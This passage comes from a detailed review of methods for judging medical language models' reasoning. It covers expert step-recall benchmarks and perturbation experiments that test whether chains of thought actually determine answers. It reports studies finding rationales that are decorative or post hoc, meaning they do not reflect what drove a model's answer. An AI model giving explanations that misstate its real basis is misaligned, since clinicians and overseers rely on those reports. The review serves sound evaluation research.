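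The physicians saw clear differences between the three models in accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople trusted all three about equally. The laypeople did rate the models differently on actionability, meaning whether an answer gave clear steps to take, and their ranking matched the physicians' ranking for accuracy. Afolabi and colleagues say that lay ratings showed little separation between the models, which is true of trust but not of actionability. The physicians hardly distinguished the models on logical consistency, the scale closest to the quality of the reasoning.

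Within each model's answers, laypeople's trust was a poor guide to accuracy, with a correlation close to zero for ChatGPT (0.03), weak for Claude (0.12) and moderate for Gemini (0.47). Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate. Trust also correlated moderately with logical consistency for ChatGPT (0.50) and Gemini (0.45), so patients may trust a consistent answer even when its facts are wrong. These results are tentative because the study had 30 answers per model and tested 45 correlations, about two of which would reach statistical significance by chance.

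### What the text does not reveal

The physicians' scales for accuracy, completeness and logical consistency measure whether the reasoning is sound, which a physician can judge without knowing what led the model to its answer. Afolabi and colleagues describe these scales as measures of faithfulness, but judging faithfulness would require that knowledge.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives the example of a medical student who has memorized that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will get many exam questions right, but will fail when the answer depends on a subtle ECG finding. Suppose this student can also write a good explanation of delirium. Two examiners who read it will agree that nothing is wrong with it.

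Readers can reliably tell whether a rationale mentions a particular influence if they know what to look for. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, a person and a model judge labelled 100 texts by whether they mentioned misleading material that the researchers had planted in the prompt, and the two agreed on 97. The researchers knew what they had planted, but a physician reading an ordinary rationale does not know what might have influenced the answer, and cannot tell from the text alone whether the stated reasons produced it.

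## Scoring explanations against expert-written reasoning

Physicians who grade explanations by hand have to start again with every new model. It is cheaper to have experts write out good reasoning for each question once, then have a model judge compare every new explanation with it.

### How step recall works

The reference reasoning for a question is a list of steps. The judge takes them one at a time and decides whether the model's rationale contains each of them. The score for the question is

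steps found in the rationale / steps in the reference reasoning

and the model's overall score is the average over all questions. Researchers call a share of this kind recall.

Suppose that the reference reasoning for the infant with silver hair has five steps:

1. Repeated bacterial infections at this age point to an immune defect.
2. Light skin and silver hair point to partial albinism.
3. The large vacuoles in the neutrophils fit a fault in the lysosomes.
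4. None of the other four options explains the loss of pigment.
5. Chediak-Higashi syndrome accounts for all the findings.

| Rationale (illustrative) | Steps found | Score | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps | 5 of 5 | 100% | None |
| All five steps, plus the claim that the disease is X-linked | 5 of 5 | 100% | One |
| Steps 1, 2 and 5 only | 3 of 5 | 60% | None |

The second rationale gets full marks despite its error about inheritance, and it scores higher than the third, which is incomplete but true. An error lowers the score only if it concerns something the experts wrote down. If they had included a step saying that the disease is autosomal recessive, the false claim would have lost the model credit for that step.

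Precision is the share of a rationale's statements that match the reference, so the second rationale would score five out of six, or 83%. But a true statement that the experts left out, such as that the disease is rare, would lower precision as much as a false one.

### MedThink-Bench

Zhou, Xie and colleagues introduced MedThink-Bench in a July 2025 preprint, *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, and *npj Digital Medicine* published a revised version that December. The benchmark has 500 questions from ten public datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA (Indian entrance-exam questions). The team removed duplicates and questions with images, and medical experts selected questions that needed several steps of reasoning. Two physicians independently annotated each question with its reasoning steps, and a third settled disagreements.

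The team tested eight general-purpose models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B) and four with extra medical training (HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, MedGemma-27B, Med42-70B and Baichuan-M1-14B). Each model reasoned step by step before answering. Ten medical professionals scored the rationales. GPT-4o-mini scored them too, once with the reference steps and once without. Without the reference steps, it had to estimate how many steps the question needed and how many of these the rationale contained.

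| Scoring method | Range of the twelve models' scores | Correlation with experts' scores | Agreement with experts' ranking of the models (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 45% to 76% | – | – |
| Judge with reference steps | 48% to 77% | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without reference steps | 82% to 91% | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Without the reference steps, the judge gave every model a high score, and its ranking was almost unrelated to the experts'. Ajmal M. and colleagues saw similar leniency when they gave GPT-4o-mini the correct diagnosis but no reference reasoning. Text-similarity measures, which compare the rationale's wording with the reference's, also did poorly, with correlations from −0.17 to 0.45.

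The high correlation with the reference steps is less impressive than it looks, because the experts and the judge probably worked from much the same list. Zhou and colleagues describe the experts' task both as counting the steps they consider necessary and as checking whether each annotated step is present. They also credit the same ten people with annotating the questions and grading the models. The result shows that GPT-4o-mini can match a rationale to a checklist about as an expert would, but not that the checklist catches everything a physician would object to, since an expert who only counts the steps present will also miss an added falsehood.

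The judge still made mistakes. In the paper's example of a "false positive", it credited a line of reasoning that Qwen3-32B had considered but later rejected. If the term means undue credit, as this example suggests, experts agreed with about 85% of the steps that the judge credited. Scores also depended on the choice of judge. Larger judges scored Llama-3.3-70B's rationales between 52% and 55%, while three small ones scored the same rationales between 70% and 89%.

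Experts needed about 62 hours to score one model's rationales, while GPT-4o-mini scored them in 52 minutes for 80 cents. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) recommends first checking a judge model against 50 to 100 responses that two or more physicians have scored. These should include poor responses, because a judge shown only good ones learns little about recognizing bad ones.

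Disagreement among physicians limits what a comparison with expert-written reasoning can show. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites MedHELM, a set of tests covering 121 medical tasks, in which clinicians had an intraclass correlation of 0.43 with each other and 0.47 with a panel of model judges.

### When reasoning scores and accuracy disagree

On MedThink-Bench, OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly (69.2%), but HuatuoGPT-o1-70B and MedGemma-27B had higher reasoning scores.

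| Model | Correct answers | Reference steps recovered |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 69.2% | Fewer than either model below |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 49.0% | 73.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 38.4% | 76.9% |

MedGemma's rationales for its wrong answers must have recovered at least 62% of the reference steps on average, even if the rationales for its right answers recovered all of them. Step recall evidently gives substantial credit to reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

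A published example shows how this happens. A 62-year-old man has spent a week in hospital after a stroke when he develops a fever, a cough and signs of pneumonia. The question asks which microbe is the most likely cause. The reference reasoning has three steps:

1. The fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection.
2. Pneumonia that starts a week after admission probably came from the hospital.
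3. *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in patients like this one.

Llama-3.3-70B recovered the first two steps and then chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. It scored two out of three even though it missed the step that decided the answer, because step recall gives the same weight to reading the blood count as to identifying the microbe.

In the same rationale, Llama called the patient's white cell count of 8,900 "slightly elevated", although it is within the normal range for adults. This error did not lower the rationale's score. The reference is also questionable, because its third step describes the case as "early-onset" hospital pneumonia, a term doctors usually reserve for about the first four days after admission.

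In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which flawed reasoning led to a correct answer, and report that the step scores detected the flaws. They mention both kinds of case as reasons that accuracy and reasoning diverge. The main text does not count how many correct answers had flawed reasoning, so MedThink-Bench adds no figure to compare with the physicians' counts.

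Part of the gap between o3 and MedGemma may come from how the team collected the text. OpenAI does not release o3's full chain of thought, so the score covers only the explanation in o3's visible output. Leaked questions are a less likely cause. The team estimated that about a quarter of the questions were in MedGemma's training data, but that would have raised its accuracy and narrowed the gap. On 200 questions with no sign of a leak, MedGemma's accuracy fell while its reasoning score hardly changed.

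### Reference steps from published case reports

MedThink-Bench has only 500 questions because writing reference steps is slow. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes its reference steps from case reports, in which doctors describe an unusual patient and often explain why they rejected other diagnoses. The team started with 98,994 reports and kept those that discussed alternative diagnoses. OpenAI's o4-mini then divided each report into the patient's case, a numbered list of the doctors' reasons and the final diagnosis. After further filtering, 14,489 cases remained, 897 of them for testing. Models have to name the disease without being given options, so these are not exam questions.

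The MedThink-Bench preprint criticizes this dataset for using model-generated reasoning as its standard. This criticism is a little harsh, because o4-mini extracted reasons that clinicians had written. Four physicians checked 100 cases and judged the reasoning steps faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93% of them.

DeepSeek-R1 recovered 64.2% of the clinicians' reasons, the most of any model whose reasoning Wu and colleagues could score. It diagnosed 32.0% of the cases correctly on a single attempt and 48.0% with ten attempts. If any of the ten attempts reached the right diagnosis, the team scored a rationale from a correct attempt, so roughly half of DeepSeek-R1's scored rationales belong to correct answers. A physician reviewed 89 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 84. The physician was checking existing decisions, which tends to produce more agreement than judging independently.

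In one published example, a flawed rationale received a full score. A patient with a transplanted liver and a history of Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body, develops psychosis. The diagnosis is schizophrenia, and the reference gives three reasons for ruling out other causes. Llama-3.1-8B, after training on other cases from the dataset, gave the right diagnosis and scored three out of three, a step recall of 100%. But it also wrote that low levels of tacrolimus, an anti-rejection drug, ruled out liver rejection due to missed doses. Low levels are expected in a patient who misses doses, so they don't rule this out.

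Length also affects the score. Models that wrote longer reasoning recovered more of the reference steps (a correlation of 0.79), perhaps because a longer text has more chances to mention each one. The score does not penalize anything else the text contains.

### MedGuideX and GPT-5

Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, tested a small medical model on the same cases. They converted recommendations from clinical guidelines into short computer programs, used the programs to generate practice questions with known answers, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on those questions. On MedCaseReasoning, the model recovered 62.77% of the clinicians' reasons, compared with 50.78% for GPT-5.

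GPT-5 was nevertheless more accurate, diagnosing 54.96% of the cases correctly against 41.36% for MedGuideX and scoring 87.43% on MedQA against 80.13%. As with o3 and MedGemma, the smaller model had a higher reasoning score despite being less accurate.

GPT-5's full reasoning is also hidden. Wu and colleagues left o3 out of their reasoning scores for this reason, arguing that the reasoning a model writes on request is not the full reasoning behind its diagnosis. In one case that Shen and colleagues print in full, GPT-5's explanation is a few dense sentences and MedGuideX's is a long paragraph. The difference of 12 percentage points is therefore between the models' written explanations, and GPT-5's hidden reasoning may include reasons that its explanation left out.

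Shen and colleagues then asked physicians to compare the two models' rationales on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, so outcome bias could not favour either model.

Two practising physicians each judged 20 cases, ten of them the same, giving 40 judgements on each question. For each case, they saw the correct diagnosis and the two responses, which were shown in random order without the models' names.

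| Which response is better? | MedGuideX | GPT-5 | Same | Reported win rate for MedGuideX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More faithful to the evidence in the case | 17 | 3 | 20 | 85.0% |
| More valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 | 79.3% |
| More complete reasoning | 36 | 3 | 1 | 92.3% |
| Clearer reasoning | 17 | 16 | 7 | 51.5% |

The win rates exclude ties. The physicians saw no difference in faithfulness to the evidence in half of their judgements, so MedGuideX's 85% win rate means they preferred it in 42.5% of all judgements. "Faithfulness" here means sticking to the facts of the case, which is part of soundness.

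The preference for MedGuideX on validity is the most relevant result because it suggests that two correct diagnoses can come with reasoning of different quality. As with Med-PaLM 2, though, the preferred reasoning may still contain errors. The largest difference was in completeness, where a model that writes more has an advantage.

MedGuideX's developers ran the comparison themselves, with only two physicians, and don't report how well the two agreed on the ten shared cases. On the sample questionnaire page they publish, the correct diagnosis is hyperlipemic abdominal crisis (severe abdominal pain caused by very high blood fats) without pancreatitis, but one of the two responses diagnoses pancreatitis. If that page came from the actual study, the model judge had accepted a wrong diagnosis, and the two responses being compared were not equally correct in every case.

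### Sound reasoning by another route

The main objection to step recall is that there can be more than one good way to reach an answer. A physician could diagnose the infant with silver hair by ruling out the other options. Common variable immunodeficiency rarely appears so early. Thymic aplasia mainly leaves children open to viruses and fungi, and neither AIDS nor leukocyte adhesion deficiency fills neutrophils with large vacuoles. That leaves Chediak-Higashi syndrome. Many physicians would accept this argument, but it contains at most two of the five reference steps, so it would score 40% or less.

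Zhou and colleagues reply in part that their judge compares each expert step with the whole rationale, regardless of order. A model can therefore rearrange the steps, or spread one over several sentences, without losing marks. However, a rationale that never uses one of the expert steps still loses the mark for that step.

Wu and colleagues accept more of the objection. They measure recall but not precision because a case report may not list every good reason, so a model is not penalized for adding others. They also describe diagnostic reasoning as subjective and say their score measures how closely a model follows the reasoning patterns of many clinicians, rather than a single gold standard. If so, a low score does not mean the reasoning is unsound, and a model can improve its score by learning what case reports usually mention. Training on the dataset raised the recall of a small model,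 Qwen-2.5-7B, from 32.4% to 48.6%, and some of that gain could be stylistic.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) avoids the problem by not requiring a match to a reference. A grader instead judges whether each step is clinically defensible given the evidence available at that point. Reasoning by elimination could get full marks under this rubric, and the false claim about inheritance would count against a rationale. But the grader needs enough medical knowledge to judge every step, and reference reasoning was meant to spare graders that work.

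Other methods from 2026 keep a reference and also try to catch errors. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), the judge marks each expected point as correct, wrong or missing, which distinguishes a model that gets a point wrong from one that leaves it out. An error on a subject that no point covers would still go undetected. For open-ended exam questions, *Medmarks* instructs its judge to treat the reference answer as correct but often incomplete, and to flag any clearly false claim separately, using both the reference and general medical knowledge. This would catch the claim that the disease is X-linked if the judge knew it was false.

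*MedPRMBench* tests whether automated checkers can find reasoning errors. For each of its 6,500 evaluation questions, it pairs a correct chain of reasoning with a corrupted one. Across the full dataset, the corrupted chains average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong. A checker that did well could examine every step of a model's rationale, including steps that no expert had listed. However, the researchers planted these errors, and errors that models make on their own may be harder to spot.

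*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links every scoring criterion to a passage in a source text. It scores specific errors, such as altering a patient's data or misusing a threshold, separately from overall correctness. The ten models tested answered almost all of its questions about guidelines correctly, but they earned less than two thirds of the points for applying evidence to clinical scenarios and less than half for working from complete laboratory reports.

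## Experiments on whether the stated reasons determine the answer

Physician review or comparison with a list of reference steps can show whether a rationale is medically correct. To test whether the rationale affected the answer, researchers change part of the rationale or part of the question and check whether the answer changes. On medical questions, most single changes leave the answer the same. A model that relied on all of its stated reasons could also keep its answer after losing one of them, so this result does not show that the reasons had no effect.

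### Cutting and corrupting the chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argued that if a chain of thought leads a model to its answer, damaging the chain should change the answer. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model at the AI company Anthropic on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and altered its chains in four ways:

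- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer straight away.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest of the chain from there.
- They reworded the chain, in case the exact wording carried hidden information.
- They replaced the chain with rows of dots, in case the model only needed more text in which to compute.

Rewording hardly affected accuracy, and the dots did not improve it, so any help the chains gave seemed to come from their content. How much the model relied on that content varied widely between question sets, as the table shows for three of the eight. The last two columns give a rough average over all the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

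| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects, some medical) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied on its chain for algebra, which it could not do well otherwise, and hardly at all for school science, which it already knew. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on the chain when it can already predict the answer confidently. The leading models now answer licensing-style questions about as well as that older model answered school science, so their answers would probably stay the same even after considerable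 damage to the reasoning.

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is altered, that doesn't prove the reasoning was unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is settled, and they note that such reasoning may still be faithful. A doctor, for example, can recognize a disease at a glance and afterwards list the findings that led to the diagnosis.

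Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the simplest version of the test on three families of openly available models. This version compares the answers a model gives with and without a chain of thought and treats a match as a sign of unfaithfulness. The researchers found that some weak models gave matching answers only because they favoured a particular letter. To correct for this, they divided the share of matches by how often a model picked the same letter when the options were shuffled. The corrected measure of unfaithfulness rose with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation (R² = 0.74).

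Answers given with and without a chain of thought often match partly because two right answers to the same question are always the same. A model that is right 95% of the time both with and without a chain must give the same answer on at least 90% of the questions, whatever its chains contain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) still uses this test. It replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful only if the answer changes.

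### Redacting what the model quotes from the case

Afolabi and colleagues applied the same logic to 100 MedQA questions and three leading models of 2025. They asked each model for an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with a reason and an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and asked the model again.

For one question, the score is

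steps whose redaction changed the answer / steps given

and the "causal density" is the average of this score over all the questions. It came to between 10% and 12%, so roughly nine steps in ten could lose their quotation without any effect on the answer.

The redaction removes text from the question without editing the chain of thought, and the model reasons afresh from the incomplete case. This tests whether the answer depended on a particular finding, whereas Lanham and colleagues tested whether it depended on a particular piece of the written reasoning. The redaction also cannot test a step such as "none of the other options affects pigment", because that step draws on medical knowledge and there is no corresponding phrase in the case to remove.

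Sometimes the redaction doesn't remove the finding. In the published example of the infant with silver hair, the model quoted "recurrent bacterial infections" in its first step. With that phrase redacted, the next sentence still says that the boy has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. A model would have no reason to change its answer, so the step would count as having no influence.

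Afolabi and colleagues also separated the redactions that spoiled a right answer ("damage") from those that corrected a wrong one ("rescue").

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal density | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Damage, as a share of redactions on questions first answered correctly | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Rescue, as a share of redactions on questions first answered wrongly | 31% | 14% | 22% |
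| Questions first answered correctly | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Questions first answered wrongly | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Accuracy after redaction | 90% | 78% | 84% |

The rescue rate is higher than the damage rate for all three models, and the researchers conclude that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them. This contradicts their own accuracy figures, which show that all three models did worse after redaction. The two rates are shares of very different numbers of questions. For ChatGPT-5, a damage rate of 5% on 92 questions is the equivalent of losing about 4.6 right answers, while a rescue rate of 31% on eight questions is the equivalent of gaining about 2.5. The same calculation gives Claude a net loss of about 7.5 points, which is consistent with the eight points in the paper's table of results but not with the one point in its text.

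The rescue rates are also very uncertain because each model gave only 8 to 14 wrong answers. The difference between damage and rescue is statistically significant only for ChatGPT-5, and only barely. Models also often give wrong answers with low confidence, so some of these answers would have been correct on a second attempt even with nothing redacted. The paper doesn't report rerunning the unredacted questions with the same prompt, which would have shown how many.

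The researchers describe 10% as a lower bound on the influence of the steps, because removing one at a time doesn't measure the combined effect of several. They also accept that a visible redaction mark may itself affect a model, and recommend trying a neutral placeholder.

### Deleting the concepts that a model cites

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* uses a similar procedure on 150 MedQA questions and six models, including GPT-4o-mini and two medical models, OpenBioLLM-8B and MedGemma-27B. Each model answered the question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, normally five. The researchers deleted the mention of one concept from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed. The "causal faithfulness score" for a question is

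concepts whose deletion changed the answer / concepts cited

One question discussed in the paper describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further tests would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini chose option A, low parathyroid hormone, on the grounds that the girl had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can affect the face, the heart and the parathyroid glands.

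| Concept cited by GPT-4o-mini | Answer after deletion | Counted as causal |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | A, unchanged | No |
| Cardiac anomalies | B, a sign of a blocked bowel | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Yes |

Three of the five deletions changed the answer, for a score of 0.60. But the case as printed mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome nor hypoparathyroidism, which are the model's diagnosis and its answer. The paper does not explain what the researchers deleted for these two. If they deleted the text of option A, the answer could hardly have stayed the same. If they found nothing to delete, the model changed its answer even though the question was unaltered.

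The second possibility is plausible, because GPT-4o-mini did not answer this case consistently. In another part of the study, the researchers had the question reworded three times in ways meant to preserve its content, and the model switched to option C for one version.

The paper reports that 23.3% of the concepts cited across all models and questions were "causally necessary". The score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). The researchers call this the correctness paradox and think it shows that a model can reach a right answer by a shortcut and then justify it with plausible medical language.

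### When several findings would each be enough

A less worrying explanation is that the cited findings may be redundant. Suppose a model chose Chediak-Higashi syndrome because of both the silver hair and the vacuoles in the neutrophils, and either finding would have been enough to pick it out from the five options. If a researcher deletes only one finding, the other still points to the right answer. Neither deletion changes the answer, so both findings count as irrelevant and the rationale scores zero, even though the model used everything it cited.

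Exam cases often contain this kind of redundancy, because exam writers include several clues to the same disease. Correct answers would then score low because they are well supported, while wrong answers would score high because the model was already close to choosing another option and almost any disturbance could change its answer.

Several of the paper's other results fit this explanation. Scores were lower on easy questions than on hard ones. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, scored 0.035 on the easy questions and 0.382 on the hard ones. Scores were also lower when a model gave the same answer each time the researchers repeated the question (a correlation of −0.466). Symptoms tend to come in groups, and deleting one changed the answer 19.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% for an anatomical finding.

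The shortcut explanation predicts much the same pattern, though. A model with a memorized answer would be stable and accurate on easy questions, and deletions would not change its answer. Deleting concepts one at a time therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. Deleting all the cited findings together would be more informative, especially if the researchers compared the result with deleting the same amount of uncited text. If the model had used its stated evidence, deleting the cited findings should change the answer much more often. None of these studies made that comparison, although Afolabi and colleagues and *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* both recommend removing several items at once.

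Some of the wrong answers might have changed anyway, and *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* does not subtract a rate of spontaneous changes from its score. But it does report how consistent each model was when asked every question ten times, and how often its answer stayed the same after GPT-4o-mini reworded the question. The table compares these figures, converted into rates of change, with the effect of deletion.

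| Model | Different answer on repeating the question | Different answer after rewording | Different answer after deleting a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 51% | 28% |
| Average | 12% | 22.5% | 25% |

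On average, deleting a cited concept changed the answer only slightly more often than rewording the question. For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as deletion did. Much of the "causal" share may therefore be ordinary instability. However, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma changed their answers more than twice as often after a deletion as after rewording, which suggests that their answers did depend on the deleted concepts.

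This control is imperfect because GPT-4o-mini may have dropped or altered some details when it reworded the questions, and the paper does not report whether the deletion runs used the same degree of randomness as the repeated ones. It also does not report spontaneous changes separately for right and wrong answers, so one can't calculate how much of the gap between 0.212 and 0.398 they explain. Accounting for them would narrow the gap if the wrong answers were less stable, which seems likely.

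The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places. The model averages and the split by correctness both imply an overall score of about 0.25, not the 0.233 in the abstract. According to a note, MedGemma's difference between right and wrong answers was not statistically significant, although the row it refers to gives a p-value of 0.01. One table lists MiniMax as the most consistent model, but MedGemma's consistency is higher in another. These discrepancies don't reverse the main result, but they make small differences between the models hard to trust.

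The models' lists of concepts varied much more than their answers. Pairs of models agreed on the answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Lists from different runs of the same model overlapped by only 3% to 13% on average. Some of this variation must come from wording if "cleft palate" and "dysmorphic features" counted as different concepts. But if a model reaches the same answer with a different list each time, no single list can be a complete account of what the answer depended on.

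### Changing the case instead of deleting from it

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, looked at the new chain of thought as well as the new answer. They tested 14 models on MedQA and three other sets of medical questions. Eleven were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. The other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

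For their main measure, Xu and colleagues made one small change to a question. They altered the patient's age or sex, negated a phrase such as "reports fever", or reversed a word describing severity. Then they checked whether the new chain mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. The table covers 10,615 edits on the 11 open models, because the researchers did not save the other three models' chains.

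| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

After 72.9% of edits, the chain did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. This share, called the "chain-decoupling rate", ranged from 26% to 96% across models. BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B had two of the highest rates, but their chains averaged about 21 words, which left little room to mention the new detail. Without those two models, the rate is 68.5%.

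In one example, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, "Which drug is given to prevent acute mountain sickness?" It correctly chose acetazolamide. They then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness, in which people who have lived at high altitude for years develop too many red blood cells. Llama's new chain of thought still discussed acute mountain sickness, and the model chose acetazolamide again.

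The chain is unsound because it clearly misstates the question. It is less clearly unfaithful, since the model seems to have answered the original question and the chain describes an answer to that question. "Decoupling" is an odd name for this outcome, because neither the chain nor the answer changed in response to the edit. The name would better suit the 16.6% of edits that changed the answer without appearing in the chain, which made up about 85% of all changed answers. In these cases, something in the question apparently influenced the model but was missing from its explanation.

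A changed answer doesn't establish that the model weighed the new detail as evidence, since small models can change their answers for trivial reasons. When Xu and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to the case, such as one about a cousin's recent travels, the nine open models without special reasoning training changed between 17% and 72% of their answers. Removing a randomly chosen sentence changed 33% to 72% of them.

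### Whether the edits called for a reaction

A model should keep its answer if the edit doesn't change the right answer. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them their combined judgement did not rule out the original answer. Xu and colleagues present this as support for their measure, since a faithful chain of reasoning should mention the edit even when the answer need not change. But it also means that the unchanged answers are not evidence of a fault, so the case rests entirely on the edit going unmentioned in the reasoning.

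A good explanation does not have to mention every detail. Roughly six in ten of the edits changed the patient's age or sex, judging from how often each type of edit applied. A physician explaining why a drug causes a certain side effect could reasonably leave out that the patient is 75 instead of 45. The measure also does not account for whether the model's original chain mentioned the detail. If it did not, there is little reason to expect the new chain to mention the replacement.

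A chain can also use a change without repeating the new word, for example by describing a long illness instead of writing "chronic", so the researchers had a model judge decide whether each chain used the change. The overall rate rose only slightly, to 74.3%. For individual models, the judge's rates differed more from those of the word search, some higher and some lower. The judge was least reliable on negations.

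The 98.5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because it includes questions that a clinician considered ambiguous. Both clinicians judged the right answer definitely unchanged for only 60.4% of questions. About a quarter of the sample were questions with an irrelevant sentence added, which no one would expect to change the answer. One clinician also judged 26.9% of the edited questions invalid, compared with 5.6% for the other. The higher figure is a substantial share if the aim is to see how a model responds to a realistic case.

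The two clinicians reviewed 75 answers that the edits had changed, and both considered ten of them (13.3%) harmful. In one case, changing the patient's age or sex led a model to treat apparent sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, as non-urgent.

### Damaging the chain or leaving it out

Xu and colleagues also edited the chains directly, which is closer to what Lanham and colleagues did. They cut a chain in half, deleted a step, altered a number, inserted a harmless remark or swapped two neighbouring steps. They then removed the final answer and had the model continue from the edited chain. Averaged over the five kinds of edit, the median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and 11 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original scores. GPT-4o scored 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82% both before and after the edits. OpenBioLLM-8B's accuracy fell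 the most, by 4.1 points.

Xu and colleagues infer that the chains did not drive the answers, but accuracy is a poor measure of this because answers that go from right to wrong can cancel out answers that go from wrong to right. According to a table in the paper's appendix, cutting the chain short changed between 11% and 53% of answers, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B changed 26% of its answers after a cut, though its average accuracy under all five edits fell by only 0.7 points. For models like this one, the chain evidently had some influence, but losing part of it was about as likely to correct an answer as to make it wrong.

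The edits were also rather mild. None inserted a false medical statement, which would be the most direct test of whether the model follows its own reasoning. Altering a number reveals little when the reasoning doesn't depend on a dose or laboratory value, and the method could pick the number in a label such as "Step 2". Deleting one step may leave a later sentence that already names the answer. The model also continued writing after the edit with access to the full question, so it could make up for the change.

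In a further test, the researchers asked the nine open models without special reasoning training to answer without writing a chain of thought. At least five of them did as well or better that way. Scores were higher with direct answers by a median of 0.4 points and an average of 4.1 points. A single chain of thought had not helped Flan-PaLM on MedQA either.

This result is evidence that models don't need a written chain to answer these questions, but it does not show that the chain has no effect when they write one. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points lower with a chain than without, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.7 points lower. A 12-point drop means that, on at least 12% of questions, asking for a chain either changed the model's answer or prevented it from giving a usable one.

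Telling a model to reason more faithfully also made little difference. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini that its answer letter must follow from the steps it had written, its answers changed slightly more often after edits that altered the clinical evidence (4.4%, up from 3.2%), but also after edits that did not (2.5%, up from 1.2%). The instruction seems to have made the model's answers slightly less stable rather than tying them more closely to the evidence.

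Xu and colleagues call a chain of reasoning "decorative" if it does not determine the answer. They say this is a weaker claim than calling the chain unfaithful, which also requires that it misdescribe what did determine the answer. A decorative chain may still give a physician a sound argument for the answer.

### Taking away the right option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and left the cases unchanged. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. The researchers argue that if a model works out the answer from the case, it should choose the new option because its answer is no longer listed.

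All six models did worse on the changed questions, even though the prompt asked them to reason step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
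| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The paper's text mixes up the falls for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, so the figures here come from its table, which is internally consistent. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest falls. All six models are now old, so the size of the falls is weak evidence about current systems.

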